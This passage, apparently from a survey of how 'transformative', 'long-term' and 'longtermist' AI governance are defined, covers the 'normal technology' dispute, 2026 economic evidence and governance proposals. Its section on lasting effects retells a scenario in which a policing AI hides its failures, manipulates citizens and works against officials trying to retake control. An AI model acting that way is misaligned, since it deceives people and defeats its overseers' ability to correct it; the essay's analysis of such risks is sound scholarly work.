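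For the same reason, fairly modest systems can qualify. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that greatly reduces the labour needed to interpret surveillance data. The software does not have to be smarter than a human analyst if a government can run millions of copies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI capabilities when they wrote might already be enough to have narrowly transformative effects in policing and warfare.

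### The "normal technology" dispute

The most prominent challenge to expectations of sudden transformation is the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They do expect AI to be transformative, despite the essay's title. In the outline of his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan begins with how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold, taking for granted that they will. In a keynote in Seoul, which the website AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". He and Kapoor therefore expect transformative AI on Karnofsky's short definition, but they disagree with many others about how fast the change will happen and how it will come about.

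They divide the process into four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn models into products, early adopters learn to use the products, and organisations restructure themselves around them. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly started even in software engineering, where adoption has been unusually fast.

The main historical evidence is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came from putting power wherever workers needed it and rearranging the factory around the assembly line. This took about 40 years and required new ways of hiring and training people and new labour laws.

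Narayanan also argues that speeding up one part of a job turns the other parts into bottlenecks. He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of software engineers' work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for delivering it. If AI reduced coding and debugging time to zero and nothing else changed, a team could produce at most 1.5 times as much. The gain would be larger if AI also did the deciding and delivering, but whether it can do so reliably is part of the dispute. Narayanan's group found that the accuracy of AI agents rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, but much less useful if its failures are unpredictable.

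Critics object that the comparison with earlier technologies fails if AI can replace human thought in general. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that used their brains. If machines also replaced brain power, it is unclear what people would turn to. The change might be larger than the industrial revolution even if it took several decades, which would make "normal" misleading. This is a good objection to the label, but it does not address the argument about pace.

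Another objection is that the pace could change. The journalist Derek Thompson praises the essay as one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI, but he also considers the opposing view that AI will write its own code and enter a cycle of recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. Electric motors did not design their successors, so the 40 years that factories needed may be a poor guide if AI can do its own research and perhaps also help companies reorganise.

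Narayanan accepts that such a discontinuity would undermine the framework, but denies that self-improvement in a laboratory would transform the economy by itself. People describe an AI system as building its successor whether it only tunes settings automatically or replaces the worldwide research community. Even a brilliant medical AI would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. This argument is convincing for medicine but less so for areas such as software and cyber-operations, where AI can test its ideas in minutes or hours and a few users could have large effects before most companies had adapted.

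*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether adaptation takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of the blame for misunderstandings of the essay. In a guide to it on their AI as Normal Technology website, they write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They also expect impacts that nobody can foresee, so they recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can adapt quickly, over trying to predict or prevent every harm.

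### AI's effects in late 2026

Economists can now measure some of AI's effects on the American economy, and so far they are small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, used a forecasting model used by Federal Reserve staff to estimate how large American GDP would have been without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but this had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. About three-quarters of the spending went on imports, which do not add to American GDP. With the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices included, GDP was about 0.6% higher.

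These figures do not measure what AI does for the people who use it, since building a data centre raises GDP even if its models turn out to be useless. Productivity is the important evidence for a transformation like the one electricity brought about. Furman sees signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large", and leaves them out of the calculation.

Other evidence suggests that the gain is small. Federal Reserve staff, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and attributed the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that probably predated the spread of generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that total factor productivity grew by just 0.07% in the year to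 the first quarter of 2026, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more labour and equipment cannot explain. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% over the same period.

Furman expects more in future. In July he told the journalist Feng Difan (2026), for the article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that growth in output per hour could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. He did not expect the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at 1.5% annual growth and in about 28 years at 2.5%. This would be a substantial gain of the kind that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone associate with general-purpose technologies, but far less than a tenfold rise in growth. Furman thought perhaps a tenth of firms had learned to use AI well, and that some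 others were temporarily less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it.

Furman thinks AI can do much more than he estimates it has done so far. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did when he chaired it. This is one former chair's judgement, and many of his colleagues disliked an earlier version of it. But if he is even roughly right, the small effect on the national economy is weak evidence of what AI could do in an office that reorganised around it.

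Research on AI itself shows a similar contrast. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models plan experiments. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or protecting a model against hostile prompts, and recruited 24 human experts. The expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same coding agent ran every experiment. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single AI chip.

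Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, a model with that advantage would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1, the value for parity with the experts. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, which don't account for speed, had doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

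So AI can now do an important part of AI research better than experts. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether it could choose which problems are worth solving, and their tasks gave quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was entirely new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this is not evidence that the models were less inventive than the experts.

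The definitions give different answers when applied to this evidence:

| Definition | What would meet it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, short version | A transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not yet visible in the economy |
| Karnofsky, AI scientists | AI able to do all of scientists' work on a technology that drives such a transition | Partly demonstrated for AI research |
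| Karnofsky, jobs and wages | AI able to do most 2016 jobs, or work earning over half of wages, at human cost | Not demonstrated |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | AI replacing people in half of economically useful work | Not met |
| Growth | The economy growing ten times as fast | Not met |
| Dafoe | AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power | Probably met |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrow | Potential for irreversible change in one domain | Probably met |
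| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, transformative | Potential for irreversible change across most of society | Probably met |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radical | Potential for change like that of the industrial revolution | Disputed |

The definitions that AI probably meets all concern what it *could* do. For instance, Carollo and colleagues cite research finding that AI appears to have the three features of a general-purpose technology: wide diffusion, related innovations and continued improvement of the core technology. This supports the view that AI could change most of society, even though the productivity gains have barely begun. AI does not meet the definitions that require a change to have happened, and it is far from meeting the one based on growth.

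None of this settles the dispute over "normal technology", because both sides can accept small economic effects today. Narayanan and Kapoor expect productivity to respond slowly because organisations have yet to adapt, while people who expect recursive self-improvement think the sharp change will come once AI can do most AI research. A better test would be whether faster AI research leads to faster progress outside the laboratory. Forecasts depend heavily on the answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that results on small, tidy tasks carry over to research at the leading laboratories.

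### Governing before the effects are visible

Current governance work uses "transformative AI" mainly as a reason to prepare. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* starts from the real possibility that such systems will arrive within about ten years. Its standard for "transformative" is like Karnofsky's, a transition at least as significant as the industrial revolution. Winter and Bullock expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, but are very unsure how and when the technology will develop and how best to govern it. Capable institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to disappear may have no time left to build them.

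Winter and Bullock reject two common responses, leaving matters to the market and imposing strict precautionary rules. Under the first, companies would have some reason to avoid disasters, but competition also rewards haste, and companies do not bear all the harm they may do to national security or democracy. Strict precautionary rules might push development into countries with weaker oversight, and governments would have to write them before knowing which risks to target. Winter and Bullock instead propose that governments build the ability to regulate without yet imposing heavy regulation. Their recommendations include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, better security for model weights, and government capacity to test models before release.

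Winter and Bullock's argument depends in large part on the scale of AI's possible effects. They reason that if a transition like the industrial revolution may be near, almost anything a government can do to improve the odds of a good outcome even slightly is worth doing. But the same reasoning could justify the strict rules they reject, if those rules improved the odds. Their proposal differs from such rules, they claim, because its measures would place only negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for whistleblower protection, but less obviously true of mandatory testing, which could delay a release.

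Their recommendations do not require anyone to prove that a particular model is transformative. The reporting and whistleblower rules concern companies that develop frontier AI, and Winter and Bullock want legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. AI's potential effects are the reason for governments to prepare, but a capability or compute criterion determines who has to report. Officials can therefore ask a company for information before the effects occur, which avoids the main weakness of defining AI by its effects.

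It also brings Winter and Bullock closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than their views on timing suggest. Both pairs want institutions that can respond to unforeseen developments. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work they admire, notes that the case for treating AI as normal does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement. In practice, the two pairs disagree about how much to spend now on preparing for a rapid transition. A ministry that expects change over decades can build expertise gradually and put more effort into helping schools and businesses adapt. If the same change could take only a few years, the ministry needs its testing staff, secure channels and legal powers before the change appears in productivity statistics.

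## Long-term AI governance: defining the field by how far ahead its effects reach

Long-term AI governance covers any AI that could affect the long-term future, however capable the AI is and however large its effects are at first. The risk researcher Seth Baum set out this definition with Jonas Schuett in 2021, while arguing for more research on how companies govern their AI work. They use "long-term" to mean outcomes over millions, billions or even trillions of years. The AI can be already in use or still decades away, and people can govern it now or much later.

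Baum and Schuett focused on companies because they ran 45 of the 72 active projects to build AGI in 2020. If one of those projects succeeds, decisions about a company's legal form or what information reaches its executives could matter long after the company no longer exists.

Maas's 2022 definition in *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* also covers existing and future AI, but it requires the work to affect AI "in ways that positively shape societal outcomes into the long-term future", whereas Baum and Schuett's definition is neutral about whether the effects are good. Suppose a company gives its founder permanent control over an extremely powerful model. That decision is probably bad, but it still counts as long-term AI governance under Baum and Schuett's definition, while Maas's includes it only if it makes the future better, or if the company at least meant it to. A year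 later Maas kept most of the sentence but replaced its ending with the words about choosing the role of advanced AI, which changed the basis of the definition from time to capability.

Maas does not specify when the long term begins, and those who do disagree widely. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) suggests that the "far future" starts about 100 years after the decision to develop or use a system. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance to survive for 300 years would easily meet that standard, but it would last for only 0.03% of a million-year period.

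### Three meanings of "long-term"

People use "long-term" to describe AI that arrives far in the future, effects that last a long time, and actions that people take much later. People often associate these, but any of them can occur without the others.

Suppose the nuclear powers agreed this year never to let software order a launch. The agreement would be long-term only in its effects, because they would be acting now, on software that already exists. If it prevented a nuclear war, people might benefit for as long as humanity lasted. Now suppose a government in 2070 capped the price of a newly invented nursing robot. The AI and the action are both decades away, but the effects might be gone by 2080.

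A system can also stay in use for a long time without having lasting effects. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) gives the example of the American B-52H bomber, a 1960s aircraft that the air force plans to fly through the 2050s. The military is slow to replace working parts, and some of its nuclear systems still ran on 8-inch floppy disks in 2016. A targeting program installed today could therefore still be running in thirty years. But if the bomber never changed the outcome of a war, the program might make no difference to anyone in 2200.

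Baum and Schuett's definition depends only on how long the effects last. Much of the earlier argument about "near-term" and "long-term" AI was instead about when the AI would arrive.

### Presentists and futurists

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides in that argument "presentists", who wanted attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted it to go to radically transformative AI that might come later.

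Baum traces the division to the early days of AI, when researchers such as I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon think as well as people. When this didn't happen, most researchers turned to narrow systems that worked, and many came to see talk of human-level AI as a threat to their respectability. A minority kept the original ambition. Other futurists came to AI through ethics because they cared about future generations and thought AI could affect them more than almost anything else.

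By 2016 the argument had become quite bitter. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote that worrying about superintelligence distracted people from racism and sexism in systems already in use. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was more than 25 years away and so not worth attention yet. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that something that far away can still be worth preparing for. Etzioni was also partly arguing against a claim Bostrom had never made, that superintelligence was imminent.

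Baum wanted presentists and futurists to stop arguing with each other. He proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for its effects on society. Societalists from both groups could then work together on persuading AI researchers to take responsibility for their work, on techniques that make any AI more beneficial, and on policy. This division would probably put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side, but it would not help a funder who could afford only one of their projects. Baum accepted that societalists would still disagree about which effects matter most.

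In his 2020 paper, Baum looked for a subject that both sides would consider important in itself. He thought researchers had neglected the period between near-term and long-term AI, and hypothesised that this period matters from both points of view. For example, the weapons of 2020 could not reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians without human help, but medium-term AI might. Presentists who cared about war would have reason to study the medium term, and so would futurists, because medium-term institutions and companies would shape whatever came next. Baum also considered that the medium term might be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists. He examined governance institutions, collective action, companies and the military, and found some support for his original hypothesis, though the answer was unclear in places.

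The paper lists six ways to distinguish near, medium and long term: by date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. Baum uses a different criterion for each end of the scale. He defines near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that exists or that developers have a clear path to building, and long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. He acknowledges that this "long-term" AI might appear within 25 years.

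### Four dimensions instead of two camps

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separate the distinction between near- and long-term research into four dimensions, each a matter of degree. "Capabilities" concerns whether the research is about current AI or much more advanced systems. "Impacts" concerns whether it is about immediate effects on society or much later ones. "Certainty" concerns how well people understand the issue, and "extremity" concerns how large the effects could be.

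Two examples show that the dimensions can vary independently. One is research on how apps that collect a lot of personal data might change people's expectations of privacy over the next century, a question Prunkl and Whittlestone raise. The other, which is invented, is a plan for paying people an income in the first months after AI becomes able to do most jobs.

| Dimension | Privacy over a century | Incomes after mass automation |
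|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing AI | Much more advanced AI |
| Impacts | Distant | Immediate, once companies use the AI |
| Certainty | The data collection is well documented, but its effect on later generations is speculative | Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, but economists can estimate the lost wages |
| Extremity | Widespread, probably moderate | Very large |

People could describe either project as long-term, the first because of its impacts and the second because of the AI it deals with. A job advertisement for "a long-term AI researcher" could therefore mean someone who does either kind of work.

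Whether the second project counts as long-term depends on the starting point researchers use to measure its impacts. If they measure from today, every impact of an AI built in 2100 is distant. Clarke and Whittlestone avoid this by measuring from the decision to develop or use the system, so the table treats lost incomes as immediate.

Prunkl and Whittlestone mainly worried that researchers would overlook the lasting effects of current AI, because the term "near-term" suggested both current systems and short-lived effects. They placed the AI Now Institute firmly among those studying the immediate effects of existing systems, and GovAI among those studying the distant effects of systems at every level of capability. They placed most of their own research on the lasting effects of near- and medium-term AI.

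They treat certainty and extremity mainly as reasons for choosing a subject. The two often conflict, because the most extreme effects are usually the hardest to know about. This conflict explains the dispute between Ng and Bostrom better than any disagreement over dates. *Bridging concerns about AI*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, goes further and calls the division into two camps a mistake.

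### How an effect of AI could last

Most effects of an invention fade. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that if Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else probably would have soon afterwards. Edison made it available earlier, but that may have made no difference to the world a century later.

They describe four kinds of effect that might not fade in this way. AI could raise or lower the chance of a global catastrophe or of human extinction. It could contribute to lock-in, where some important feature of the world, such as who holds power, becomes fixed for an extremely long time. It could also cause some other "trajectory change" that makes the world better or worse at every later point, such as eliminating all disease.

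These effects could come about in five areas, including science, cooperation and conflict, and power. AI that runs experiments by itself could speed up scientific discovery, including discoveries that make it easier to engineer a dangerous pathogen. AI could help states make promises that others can rely on, but AI border-patrol systems might also fire on each other by accident and start a war. It could also concentrate power, because a company with more data and computing resources can build better products, win more customers and collect still more data. A group that became dominant this way could use AI surveillance to suppress opposition, and could embed its aims in AI systems whose goals, unlike those of human heirs, would not change.

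The fourth area is epistemics, meaning how people produce information and decide what to believe. AI could help people reason about hard problems. But if many rival groups used it for skilled persuasion, it could also leave nobody sure which sources to trust, and such a society might handle a severe pandemic much worse.

The last area is the values that shape humanity's future. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that competition has usually mattered more than anyone's values. Japan's rulers, for example, largely did without firearms for over 200 years, until the threat of Western colonisation forced them to change this policy. AI might free people from such pressure by helping rivals cooperate, but AI with the wrong goals might end human control over the future.

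Clarke and Whittlestone illustrate that last possibility with a policing example based on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A government trains AI to reduce *reported* crime because it can't directly measure actual crime. At first, policing improves. The government comes to rely on the system and trains fewer officers, so returning to human policing becomes expensive. As the system becomes more capable, it also lowers reported crime by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. The gap between reported and actual crime grows, and so does the system's ability to conceal it. Eventually some officials try to take back control. This would make reported crime rise, which the system was trained to prevent, so it works against them. If the same thing happens in business and legislation, where anyone who refuses to automate falls behind, people may permanently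 lose control over important decisions.

The story depends on nobody finding out in time. Many countries already survey households about crimes that victims never reported, and those surveys would reveal the gap between reported and actual crime unless the system could corrupt them too. The early steps are much more plausible than the later ones. Clarke and Whittlestone note that predictive policing software already has a small version of this problem, because it is designed around reported crime rather than actual crime.

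### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The policing story is gradual, whereas most writing on existential risk from AI has been about sudden disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, holds that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be a single decisive moment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses the term "decisive" hypothesis for the usual view that existential risk from superintelligence comes from abrupt, large-scale events.

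Kasirzadeh contrasts it with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Greenhouse gas emissions are similar, since each seems minor but together they may do irreversible damage.

Kasirzadeh's main example is a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and household devices give criminals millions of ways into computer networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot organise a joint response because hardly anyone believes what they are told. Regional conflicts grow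 into larger wars. A society with stable markets and trusted institutions would have been much more likely to recover from the same blackout.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has always recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Covid shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the economies it disrupted largely recovered.

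Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity a reason to monitor them more closely, and wants regulators to look for early signs that society is becoming fragile. That is sensible, but Kasirzadeh lists which signs to look for as an open question.

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that both this account and Kasirzadeh's scenario include only feedback that makes matters worse. But people who lost their jobs to AI might strike, vote for a ban or sabotage data centres. Their resistance could halt the decline, or start a serious conflict long before AI became powerful enough to cause one by itself. This is a strong criticism of the scenarios as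 forecasts. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but doesn't explain why resistance would fail to make them last.

If accumulative risk is real, long-term AI governance needs many more participants. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the international regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do to find risks to the whole banking system. An electricity regulator or a labour ministry could then be doing long-term AI governance even if it never considers superintelligence.

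Others have already used the idea of accumulative risk to extend the field's boundary. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that falling shared prosperity and unequal access to AI seem like short-term problems but could polarise society and lead to catastrophe. The word "accumulative" has also begun to lose its connection with the far future. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses it for harm that builds up through a person's repeated conversations with AI, which it distinguishes from existential risk.

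### When "long-term AI" is only a few years away

Human-level AI is now expected so much sooner than before that "long-term AI" has become a confusing name for it. Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, recalls in *Rising Tide* that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought it might come within 10 or 20 years, while people with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. She wrote in the headline that even "long" timelines had become "crazy short". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this was true only in technology circles, and that two months earlier a room full of computational physicists had laughed at the suggestion that AI might soon replace them.

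Estimates of when AGI arrives now range from the past to the middle of the century. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*. A panel of experts and forecasters surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050, Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"). Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform top experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, a far more demanding standard than Chen and colleagues use.

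Under Baum's 2020 definition, "long-term AI" either exists already, will arrive before the end of the decade or is more than twenty years away. Baum warned that the labels would shift with time. A definition based on lasting effects does not have this problem. If human-level AI arrived in 2028 and could help a dictator lock in power, preventing that would count as long-term governance even if the whole episode took two years.

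The ambiguity can also be convenient for AGI's promoters. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that they present AGI as both near and distant, which sustains investment now and delays when they can be held to their promises. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch works mostly on present problems, so Baum might once have called it presentist. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) nevertheless takes long-term risks seriously, but objects to the attention that AGI receives while highly capable existing models urgently need governance.

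### Almost anything might affect the far future

The main weakness of the time-span criterion is the word "could". Taken literally, it makes Baum and Schuett's definition include the governance of every AI system, since any AI system could have distant effects. For example, a navigation app might delay someone by a minute, two strangers might meet as a result, and their great-grandchild might start a war. Baum and Schuett surely mean something stricter, but they don't specify how likely the effect has to be.

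Requiring the effect to be *likely* to last leads to the opposite problem. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance *d* that something undoes an effect. Then

chance that the effect survives *T* years = (1 − *d*)^*T*.

If *d* is 1%, an effect has a 37% chance of surviving for a century and a 0.004% chance of surviving for a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk *d* would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. No treaty, company or constitution is anywhere near that stable. Extinction would be, because nobody would be left to reverse it. Extreme lock-in might be too, if those in power could use AI to lower *d* every year by making their own overthrow less likely.

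If long-term governance had to have probable effects over millions of years, it would include little besides work to prevent extinction or permanent lock-in. With Clarke and Whittlestone's figure of 100 years, an effect has an even chance of lasting if its risk of ending is about 0.7% a year, so many ordinary laws and institutions could qualify. The choice between 100 years and a million changes what the field includes far more than the small differences in wording between Baum and Schuett's definition and Maas's.

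A more workable approach is to ask *how* an effect would last. Anyone who calls a project long-term would have to identify a mechanism, such as lock-in, and explain why other people would not soon undo the effect or bring it about anyway. Biased sentencing software is a good test case. Baum suggested in 2018 that present cases of racial bias might have little effect on the far future, while Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices caused by current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. One possible mechanism is that longer sentences make families poorer, which leaves them with less political influence to get the software changed. Researchers could look for evidence of each link over a few decades, even though they could never observe the result after a million years.

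Long-term effects are also hard to predict. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected less progress than occurred. If forecasts covering a year and a half were wrong, detailed predictions about the year 3000 deserve little trust. University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when effects may be close enough to predict but not yet too entrenched to change.

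People can look ten years ahead and still care about much longer periods, if they can recognise decisions that will be hard to reverse. Bostrom similarly argued in 2002, in a passage that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, that near-term choices may determine whether a catastrophe becomes inevitable, even though it may take a long time to unfold. People also can't always wait until they know how much time they have. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some work has to start early even though it would help only if advanced AI arrives late.

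Governments can also prepare early, as Winter and Bullock recommend. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring that the United States built up in the 2020s would be valuable even if transformative AI did not arrive until 2050. But measures that are useful whatever happens are hard to classify as near-term or long-term. A government might hire the same people to test AI models whether it wanted to protect next year's elections or the very long-term future.

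## Longtermist AI governance: defining the field by its moral motive

AI governance work is longtermist if the people who do it care about the very long-term future, whatever kind of AI they work on.

### Motive, priorities and social ties

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* quotes three definitions of longtermist AI governance. In one, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, defined the field as "longtermism-motivated" research, practice, advocacy and talent-building. He sometimes called the same work "transformative AI governance" because that sounded more concrete, but he considered "longtermist" more precise.

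*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) defines the field as AI governance work motivated by concern for AI's very long-term impacts. This is slightly broader than requiring people to be longtermists, since someone can worry about AI's effects on the distant future without accepting longtermism as a general moral view. Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked in the field. Around the same time, Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people worldwide were primarily longtermists.

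The remaining definition adds social ties. It describes a field that is "intellectually and sociologically related to longtermism" and that prioritizes whatever matters most for humanity's long-term trajectory, often extreme risks and opportunities. The wording probably comes from Dafoe, who Muehlhauser believed had coined the term. Dafoe's handbook chapter describes one part of the field in very similar words, but that passage mentions neither longtermism nor social ties, so the quotation may come from an earlier draft.

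Together, the definitions contain three tests, based on a person's motive, priorities and social circle, and the same person can pass some and fail others. Suppose a lawyer drafts rules to stop any AI company from seizing permanent power, and her motive is to protect her own children. She fails the test of motive but passes the test of priorities, because a permanent seizure of power would greatly affect humanity's long-term trajectory. If she also works at an institute that longtermists founded and regularly attends effective altruism conferences, she passes the social test too.

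A convinced longtermist might audit tax software to gain experience for a later job in AI policy. This person has a longtermist motive, but their current work addresses other priorities. Muehlhauser advised longtermists to consider building up experience and credibility in this way because it was so unclear which policies they should pursue.

Funding further complicates the test of motive. Muehlhauser's team chose its grants for longtermist reasons, but he reported that most of the money for AI governance went to people who, as far as he knew, did not sympathise with longtermism and might never have heard of it. Under his definition, the grantmaking counts as longtermist AI governance, but much of the work it funded does not.

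Clarke's overview has a similar problem. It defines the field by motive, but a commenter pointed out that many of the reports and institutions it lists did not have longtermist motives. For example, it lists CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, under several headings, although very few people there approached these issues as longtermists. Clarke agreed. He had chosen many of the examples because longtermists found them useful.

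### From longtermism to AI governance

The longtermist argument for AI governance begins with the premise that people's lives matter equally whenever they live, so that, other things being equal, a death in 2300 is as bad as a death today.

The next premise is that the future could contain far more people than the present. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a main estimate of 10^24 future lives. Their most restricted estimate is 10^14, which is equivalent to ten billion new people per century for a million years.

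The large number of future people would not matter if nobody alive today could predictably affect their lives. Longtermists therefore need to show that people today can, and usually point to extinction and lock-in, which people could prevent now but nobody could reverse later. They add that advanced AI is one of the most likely causes of such outcomes, and that better governance can reduce the risk.

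Greaves and MacAskill put numbers on these last steps. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The spending would then lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in a trillion for each $100. On average, $100 would save 100 lives if 10^14 future lives are at stake, and a trillion if 10^24 are. Nobody measured the probabilities, but the result is so large that they could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and, on the main estimate, the spending would still look better than almost anything else.

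People who accept all these premises can draw either a weak or a strong conclusion. Weak longtermism holds that improving the long-term future is *a* key priority, which a government or donor still has to weigh against poverty and disease today. Strong longtermism, as Greaves and MacAskill define it, holds that in today's most important decisions, an option can be close to the best overall only if it is close to the best for the far future. They also claim that the benefits of such options lie mostly in the far future.

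This is a claim about which options have the best results. Greaves and MacAskill argue separately that people *ought* to choose those options, because the stakes are high enough to outweigh ordinary reasons for doing something else. Both conclusions support AI governance. Under strong longtermism, however, a reliable programme that saves many lives this decade could rank below an AI project with a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

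The argument for preventing extinction also depends on the premise that it would be a great loss if future people never existed. Many people reject this premise, since someone who never exists cannot miss anything. The argument for preventing a permanent dictatorship does not depend on it in the same way, because people will exist with or without the dictatorship. They might be different people in each case, though, which makes it harder to say who benefits.

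### The case without future generations

Governments may not need any of these premises to justify spending on AI governance. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations do not matter.

Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If people would typically pay $1,000 each to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million for a measure that saves one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million.

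Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Spread evenly over the decades, these give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

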